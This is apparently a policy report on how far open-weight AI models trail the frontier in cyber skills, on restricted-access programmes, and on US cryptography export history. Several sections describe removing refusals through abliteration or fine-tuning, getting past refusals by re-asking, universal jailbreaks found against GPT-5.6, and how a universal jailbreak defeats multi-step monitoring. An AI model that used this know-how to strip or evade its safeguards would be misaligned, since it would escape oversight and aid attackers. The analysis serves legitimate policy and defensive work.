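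Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change in the estimated lag from three months to four as a slight widening. The evidence for that is weak, since four months is well inside the interval around the earlier estimate. Epoch AI had also changed its method, from averaging across levels of ability to averaging across days.

Other estimates of the lag are similar or somewhat longer. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

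### Cyber skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

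AISI used 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a web application or breaking a cipher. The tasks range from problems that a data analyst with little security knowledge could solve to eight that normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

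| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

Both open-weight models did worse on the long attack, as OpenAI's cheaper models had. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty following a long plan. AISI also has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag as weaker evidence. None of the networks had defenders trying to stop the attack.

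The open-weight models were much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short tasks that both models always solved. At those prices, an attacker could buy about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar skill.

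CAISI agreed with AISI's shorter figure, finding GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on cyber benchmarks. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

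K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April, so an open-weight developer matched that first success in about three months. But by then the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

The difference was larger in writing exploits. The Decoder reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. These results are preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone.

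By October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had taken the open-weight lead in cyber. Barry uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April), but caution that some scores on this index come from only a few tests.

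A model six months behind the frontier can still do serious damage. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used each fix to identify the flaw and built a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each and without human help. The same approach failed against Chrome.

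No clear public estimate exists of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in dangerous biology skills. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. GPQA includes biology questions, but they are academic, and the scores are too close to the maximum to show much about the lag. It would be a guess to assume that the lag in biology is the same as in cyber skills.

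### Why the two lags moved in opposite directions

The general lag rose from about three months to four, while the cyber lag measured by AISI fell from between 6 and 10 months to between 4 and 7. Open-weight models started much further behind in cyber, so their developers had more room to catch up. Those developers have also put great effort into coding and tool use, which hackers need too. CAISI's results support this explanation, because it measured both lags for GLM-5.2 and found the model six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber.

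A shorter lag in months also doesn't have to mean a smaller gap in ability:

lag in months = gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month

When the frontier speeds up, an open-weight model's lag in months can shrink even as the gap in ability grows. If the frontier gains 1 point a month, a model 6 points behind lags by six months. If the frontier then gains 3 points a month, a model 12 points behind lags by only four months. Closed models improved very quickly at hacking in early 2026, and AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in April. K3's ExploitBench score shows how wide the gap could be even when the lag in months looked short.

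The estimates also cover different periods. Epoch AI's October 2025 figure covers almost three years, while AISI compared a few models from 2025 with two from 2026. It is also unclear whether the cyber lag is still narrowing, because Barry's estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of AISI's range. But he used different tests, which could explain why his estimate is that high.

### Models that run on one gaming card

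The leading open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Even compressed to about half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, which is the combined memory of 47 top gaming graphics cards. Attackers can rent enough chips to run such a model privately, but this costs money and leaves a customer record with the cloud company.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far behind the frontier someone would be with a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. The card can hold a compressed model of up to about 40 billion parameters. The best such models trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, depending on the test:

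| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 7.3 months |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 7.4 months |
| Users' preferences between answers (LM Arena) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that small open-weight models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in real use than on benchmarks. The longest lag in the table is on the test where users write their own questions. That lag was shrinking, though, because small models were gaining about 125 points a year and frontier models about 80.

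This estimate has no clear public update, but Epoch AI's 2026 scores allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had already scored higher, at 147.3, in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. That is within the 2025 range, assuming the downloadable version performs as well as the one Alibaba hosts.

The lag for hacking on a gaming card is probably longer. Epoch AI's 40-billion-parameter limit assumes the model works with only about 8,000 tokens at a time. At 20,000 tokens, the model's working memory leaves room on the card for only about 25 billion parameters. A long attack can involve millions of tokens, so the attacker has to use a smaller model, discard much of what the model has seen or accept much slower answers.

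### The AISLE test of small models

In AISLE's April 2026 experiment, small open-weight models recognised flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, but only after AISLE had picked out the relevant code for them. An invented example shows how much that help matters. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions contains a serious flaw, and a small model recognises it 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound functions. The model looks 90% accurate if it is shown only the flawed function, but running it over the whole program produces about 500 false alarms and at most one real finding. A test that uses only flawed code would even give a perfect score to a model that flags every function, though such a model would be useless for searching a whole program.

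Many flaws also arise from how distant parts of a program interact, and whoever selects the right snippets has already noticed that they belong together. Mythos had to find the flaws without that help, so the experiment doesn't show that small models can replace it.

However, attackers sometimes get the same help. In Lee's Firefox experiment, the published fix pointed GLM-5.3 to the faulty code, and anyone can read such fixes. A small model that can recognise a flaw only when shown it might therefore still be useful against software that people are slow to update. But an attacker must also build a working attack, and AISLE's experiment is much weaker evidence that a small model could do that.

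### Removing safeguards from downloaded weights

Users can remove a downloaded model's refusals in two main ways. They can fine-tune the model on a modest number of examples in which it complies. They can also use abliteration, which compares the model's internal activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress that pattern. The model keeps nearly all its other abilities.

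Often an attacker doesn't even need to do that. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the material when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

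This is the best evidence that open-weight developers can build lasting safeguards, but it has limits. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs less than $10 at the 2024 prices used earlier. A well-funded group could train for far longer if it could find enough suitable text. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering is likely to work less well for hacking, because a model that understands programs deeply can work out a lot about how to break them.

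Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). There is no clear public test of whether further training can restore that ability. The *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that changes made late in training are easier to reverse than filtering the training data, but even a reversible change makes an attacker do extra work.

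### When an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's safety report on 3 September 2026. If the lags stay the same, adding them to that date gives a rough forecast of when an open-weight model will match it:

| Assumption | Date of match |
|---|---|
| General lag of 4 months | early January 2027 |
| General lag of 6 months, Epoch AI's stricter rule | early March 2027 |
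| Cyber lag of 4 to 7 months (AISI) | January to early April 2027 |
| Cyber lag of 6 to 7 months (Barry) | March to early April 2027 |
| Gaming-card lag of 6 to 12 months | March to September 2027 |

The cyber scores give a similar date. Closed models rose from 157 in March to 171 in September, when Astra came out, a gain of about 2.3 points a month. GLM-5.3 still led the open-weight models in late October with 160. If open-weight models improve at the same pace, they would gain the remaining 11 points in a little under five months and reach Astra's level in mid-March 2027.

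The forecast for when an open-weight model will match Astra's general ability depends heavily on how much K3.1 Pro has improved. Mantell and Stewart give Astra a general score of 169, while the preliminary estimate for Kimi K3 in July was 155.5. Moonshot's models had gained about 7 points in the six months before that. At that rate, an open-weight model wouldn't reach 169 until about the end of May 2027. But if K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 166, open-weight models were only three points short by November, and January looks realistic. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro has already beaten Astra.

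Open-weight models will probably take longer to match Astra's hacking than its general score. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards off, Astra broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, though it had completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones in only one of ten, so an open-weight developer would first have to catch up with Sol and then match OpenAI's improvement from Sol to Astra.

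Developers' decisions could also lengthen the lag. Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's exploit writing, so the most capable open-weight model may not be the most dangerous one. Other companies might do the same or keep their best weights private, and closed developers could make distillation harder. But such restraint would make the forecast wrong only if every developer able to match Astra exercised it, because a single release would make the ability available to everyone.

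## What restricting access has achieved

Until an open-weight model catches up, anyone who wants the newest hacking skills has to use a model that runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can refuse access. In 2026, AI companies and the US government used that power in several ways.

### Release to selected partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Over 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

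OpenAI took the same approach on 5 November, giving a few approved customers first access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security research (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Google also lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

### General release with dangerous uses blocked

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public but blocked "dual-use" cyber work, which could help either an attacker or a defender. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September on similar terms, with strong safeguards for ordinary users and fewer for approved defenders.

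In April, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks users' identities, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access introduced in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for people whose jobs include building exploits or simulating attacks. OpenAI measured how many advanced requests, such as linking several exploits, its models completed at each level.

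| Model and access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue makes little difference on this test because it removes only the filters around the model, and Sol itself still refuses most of these requests.

Anthropic moved to a similar system on 6 October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

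Because approval matters so much, approved accounts are worth stealing. Justin Beals, who runs a security start-up, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations cleared to use restricted AI tools become "high-value targets". One group had already gained access to Mythos through a vendor's systems.

### Government intervention

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

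The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Outsiders can't tell from his statement whether the models had become harder to misuse.

The government also influenced the release of GPT-5.6. According to Lawfare, OpenAI limited the first preview to selected partners at the government's request.

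### How much time the restrictions bought

| Restriction | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models for partners only | 7 April to Fable 5's release in June | about 2 months |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June | 18 days |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |
| Delay of GPT-6 Astra, from its announcement | early August to 3 September | about 4 weeks |

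All of these are short compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag in cyber capabilities. The export order lasted 8% to 15% of that time. A delay this short is useful if a developer needs two weeks to repair a faulty safeguard, but gives a hospital or water company very little time to prepare.

The block on dangerous uses lasts longer, as it stays in place after a model's release. It delays attackers until somebody defeats the safeguards, steals the weights or publishes an equally capable open-weight model, or until a rival company releases a similar model with weaker safeguards.

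How long attackers had to wait for a model close to Mythos Preview depended on whether they could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Project Glasswing began. By 7 May, tests suggested it was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Attackers who could get past the safeguards therefore waited only about two weeks. The rest had to wait for an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which was just behind GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index in late October, more than six months after Glasswing began.

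On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models "within 6 to 12 months", though OpenAI nearly had one already.

### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

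By October, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July. That figure comes partly from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. There is no clear public total of how many of these flaws the partners have fixed.

More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but agreed that only 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

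Anthropic gives several reasons for the low number. Most reports were less than 90 days old, and some projects patch flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also describes a shortage of people to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write it up and design a repair. Many maintainers are volunteers who already receive a flood of poor reports written by AI. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

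The backlog has grown since then. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, tracks Anthropic's public ledger of its findings.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added about 1,500 findings a week and recorded about two fixes a week. Garrity calls this "a staggering failure".

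Those numbers overstate the failure. The ledger opened in May with 23,019 findings, exactly the number Anthropic gave for its open-source scans, so it probably leaves out most of what partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the ledger records as fixed. Most of the 37,966 findings are also unconfirmed. Anthropic says it verified about 5,500 open-source flaws between April and October, and the 217 recorded fixes would be 4% of those. The ledger also misses some fixes, since Garrity has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, but even if maintainers had fixed all of them, that would be only 8% of the verified total.

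Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of those 442 flaws. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that most users installed the patches in time, and the count doesn't include the thousands of flaws that nobody has published yet.

Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports without a human check first, and by 22 May it had sent 1,129 unchecked reports. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends such reports to open-source projects that opt in. This saves Anthropic time but leaves the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet judged the other nine.

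Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sells to the public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Not all of these were serious, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 75 serious flaws patched in open-source software. But it suggests that having staff who can approve and install a repair mattered more than having the strongest model.

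Each stronger model also finds flaws that earlier ones missed. After Mozilla's work with Mythos, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study that used GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders will therefore need time to fix newly found flaws whenever a much better model appears, and many haven't finished fixing the ones Mythos found in April.

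### How well the safeguards held

GPT-5.6 has the most detailed public record. OpenAI gave AISI several rounds of access to test the safeguards before release. In every round, often within hours, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber (ways past the safeguards that work on many different requests). The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full hacking skill. OpenAI worked to close each gap AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more.

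AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the rules, and it could see immediately which messages the filters had flagged. Criminals would lack this information and might lose their accounts while trying, but a skilled and patient group could probably still get past the safeguards.

The safeguards stopped most hacking attempts in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. The model solved 83% of the tasks with blocking off, 10% with it on, and none after further repairs.

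The monitoring system missed 19.4% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult cyber cases, but it probably misses a smaller share in ordinary use. When an attack is long, the system also has many chances to catch it. If it missed each risky step independently 19.4% of the time, an attacker would get three steps past it only 0.7% of the time (0.194³). The misses aren't independent when the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same trick can work at every step, so OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about single mistakes.

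A criminal can either try to get past the safeguards on a closed model, whose provider keeps records, or download a weaker model that can be used without them. Safeguards on a company's best closed model protect most when the downloadable alternative is much worse.

### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

Strict filters also block honest users. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. To reduce the inconvenience to users, it lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

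This is sensible while the weaker model can't do much harm. A student whose homework question triggers the filter still gets an answer, and an attacker gets only poor help. But if the weaker model is also dangerous, the retry gives the attacker a second chance. If a company sent requests blocked on Sol to Luna, an attacker might do better on Luna, which has the same High rating for cyber but lacks one of Sol's safeguards.

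The company could apply equally strict filters to the weaker model, but then it would block the student again. It could keep an older model running just for retries, but that takes up chips, and each year the answers would fall further below what honest users are used to. Or it could accept that the weaker model is dangerous by the company's own rating and ask whether it can do anything that downloadable models can't. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scores higher than GPT-5.4 on Epoch AI's cyber index, so sending an attacker to GPT-5.4 probably adds little risk, even though OpenAI rates that model High. As open-weight models improve, companies can safely use stronger models for retries, but only because attackers already have something as good.

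### The cost of checking cheap models

A check that costs the same for every model takes a larger share of a cheap model's price. Sol costs $30 per million output tokens and Luna costs $6. If monitoring all of Sol's output costs 20% of its price, which is the share of compute that OpenAI reported for its internal monitoring, then it costs $6 per million tokens. Using the same monitor on Luna would cost as much as Luna itself.

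Companies avoid most of this cost by checking conversations in two stages, as OpenAI does. If a fast classifier sends only 2% of conversations to the expensive monitor, the monitor costs 12 cents per million tokens, which is 0.4% of Sol's price and 2% of Luna's. The classifier adds to this cost because it runs on every conversation, but it is much cheaper to run.

The cost of verifying customers is harder to reduce. If an identity check costs $2, it takes 4% of the revenue from a customer who spends $50 a year on Sol, but 20% from one who uses the same amount of Luna for $10. A company would probably verify only customers who ask for sensitive help, and would have to rely on filters for everyone else.

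There is little evidence of what these checks cost, and no clear public figure for any cheap model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring Astra's use of tools comes at "significant compute cost", without giving a number. That monitoring looks for harmful behaviour by the model itself, not misuse by customers, and Astra is a flagship model. OpenAI attributes Luna's lighter safeguards to its lower abilities, so they are not clear evidence that checking a cheap model costs too much.

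Falling prices could also solve part of the problem. A monitor must be capable enough to recognise a dangerous request, and models that can do this get cheaper every year, as do models that can carry out the request. If both prices fall equally fast, monitoring will make up the same share of a cheap model's price as it does now.

### Small defenders

Early access went mostly to large organisations. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, about four to five times the price of Sol. Small security firms outside the programme had to compete with rivals that had a better model, and they often couldn't get full help from the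 public models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

Anthropic's main reply is that small organisations run software made by large ones. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, every clinic and school that installs the update benefits without having to use an AI model. This is a good reason to give large software makers access first, since an hour of access protects far more people there than at a single school.

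Restricting access works less well for open-source projects, which have a backlog of Anthropic's own reports. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. But credits pay for using a model, and maintainers mainly lack time to review what the models produce. Some of Anthropic's credits are for writing patches, which could help more than more scanning.

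Since August, Anthropic has also been putting Mythos 5 inside security products. A customer gets a list of flaws or a suggested patch but can't give the model other instructions, such as a request for an exploit. Small organisations can get much of the benefit without an approval process, while attackers get much less. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, is open only to customers on its business plan and runs only on code they own.

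A company that wants to test its own network by simulating an attack still needs the higher levels of access. Individuals can apply to OpenAI's programme, but they must prove who they are and use a hardware security key. That is a modest burden for a professional, but a part-time administrator at a small hospital may never apply. That hospital will depend on its suppliers for patches and on its own staff to install them.

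## How the United States controlled cryptography exports and why it stopped

The longest American attempt to keep powerful software out of foreign hands was the control of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the early Cold War until January 2000, companies generally needed the government's permission to sell strong encryption abroad, and they often did not get it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to remain able to read them.

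By the 1990s, banks, software companies and internet users wanted strong encryption too. The government relaxed its export controls in stages, mostly by allowing longer keys, but each length it allowed soon looked too short to be secure.

### Key length

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If the cipher has no flaws, an attacker has to try possible keys until the message makes sense. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

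The table shows how long an attacker would need to try every key at 88 billion keys a second, the speed of a 1998 machine discussed below. On average, the attacker would find the right key in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 435,000 years |
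| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

Computers also get faster. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, assumed that processing speed at a given price doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, each bit added to a key protects a message for another 18 months against an attacker with a fixed budget, and 16 extra bits protect it for another 24 years.

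Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie helped invent, lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. It needs much longer keys than ordinary cryptography because attackers have mathematical shortcuts. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) equates an ordinary 64-bit key with a public key of about 650 bits.

### Encryption as a munition

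After the Second World War, governments and their armed forces bought almost all cryptographic equipment, so the State Department controlled its export as a munition, along with weapons. Goods with both civilian and military uses came under the Commerce Department, whose rules were gentler. The National Research Council compared the two systems as they stood in 1996:

| | State Department (munitions) | Commerce Department (dual-use goods) |
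|---|---|---|
| Approval | Usually a licence for each export | Often no licence for each export |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Equivalent products sold abroad | The department could ignore them | The department had to consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

A seller of munitions also had to name the final customer. Software companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who that was.

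The military lost its near-monopoly on cryptography in the 1970s. Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and a year later the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher developed at IBM, to protect its sensitive but unclassified information. The NSA tried to restrain academic research. According to the National Research Council, an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a conference talk on work by Hellman's group at Stanford could break export law. Stanford's lawyers looked into it and the talk went ahead. The NSA also hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers could voluntarily send the agency their papers.

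The government had more success in controlling products. A typical American computer company made over half its sales abroad. Selling a separate version overseas was expensive, and foreign customers could tell that they were getting the worse one. Many companies therefore sold everybody the same version, with weak encryption or none. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value export controls at least as much for limiting encryption at home as for limiting it abroad, since it had no domestic law against strong encryption and little prospect of passing one.

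The controls had exceptions. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions, and by 1990 the Commerce Department had taken over export controls on products that only checked a user's identity, without hiding any text.

### The 40-bit allowance

In 1992, the software industry and the government agreed on faster export approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. The software had to use RC2 or RC4, two secret ciphers owned by RSA Data Security. If it used public-key cryptography to exchange keys, those public keys could be at most 512 bits long. The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter, *Defense Trade News*, and could change them without asking for public comment.

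The National Research Council's committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer could already find a 40-bit key in about a month by trying every possibility. That was poor protection for a company's product plans, but 40-bit encryption could still have caused problems for the NSA if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to identify messages worth recording, which is too little time to break the encryption first.

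In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The message was a fictitious customer's order to Netscape, which made the leading web browser. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. Both tried keys until one worked, without exploiting a flaw in the cipher. At the student's rate of 830,000 keys a second, trying every 56-bit DES key would have taken about 2,750 years, so DES still looked safe from anyone with similar equipment.

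### PGP and the printed page

In 1991, the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. People copied the program over the internet, and it was soon used around the world. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether Zimmermann had broken export law.

While the case was open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily convert back into a working file. The government didn't challenge the book, and in January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect the book was connected to that decision, because a trial would have raised the question of why Zimmermann could go to prison for distributing code that anyone could export in print.

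Officials had already defended that distinction in 1994, when they ruled that an engineer, Philip Karn, could freely export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs but needed a licence to export a diskette with the same programs on it.

### Clipper and key recovery

The government also tried to make strong encryption acceptable by keeping a way to decrypt it. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit cipher. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into parts that investigators with legal authority could combine to decrypt a suspect's calls. Anyone else trying to break the cipher by guessing keys would face 2^24, or almost 17 million, times as many possible keys as with DES. The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but hardly anyone bought it.

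In 1995, officials offered to relax controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys. They made their next offer on 1 October 1996, by then calling the idea "key recovery" because "key escrow" had a bad reputation. Under this offer, companies could export 56-bit DES products quite freely for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery during that time.

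President Clinton's executive order of 15 November 1996, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. A rule in the Federal Register (1996) implemented the change on 30 December. In a memorandum accompanying the order, the White House (1996) cited the economic importance of the encryption market as one reason for the move, but warned that international criminals could use exported products to threaten Americans.

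Companies gained less from the transfer than they might have expected, because encryption kept much of the stricter treatment it had received before moving to the more lenient Commerce Department. The order exempted encryption from the department's usual foreign availability test. The new rules allowed 90 days for a decision but set no limit once officials had referred a case to the President. They also ruled out judicial review.

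The emphasis on criminals also divided the government. Key recovery suits the police, who investigate named suspects and can get a court order for each one. It is much less useful to an intelligence agency that secretly scans large volumes of foreign traffic. Diffie and Landau say intelligence officials pushed less hard for the controls once they saw the proposals no longer met their needs.

In September 1998, a few months before the two years were up, the government dropped the key-recovery condition and allowed freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits, but by then many customers wanted 128-bit keys.

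### The National Research Council's advice

The National Research Council had published its study in mid-1996. Its committee concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages", and that the public could debate the policy properly without seeing classified evidence. Many opponents of the controls had expected the committee to side with the government. A former senior State Department official chaired it, and 13 of its 16 members held security clearances.

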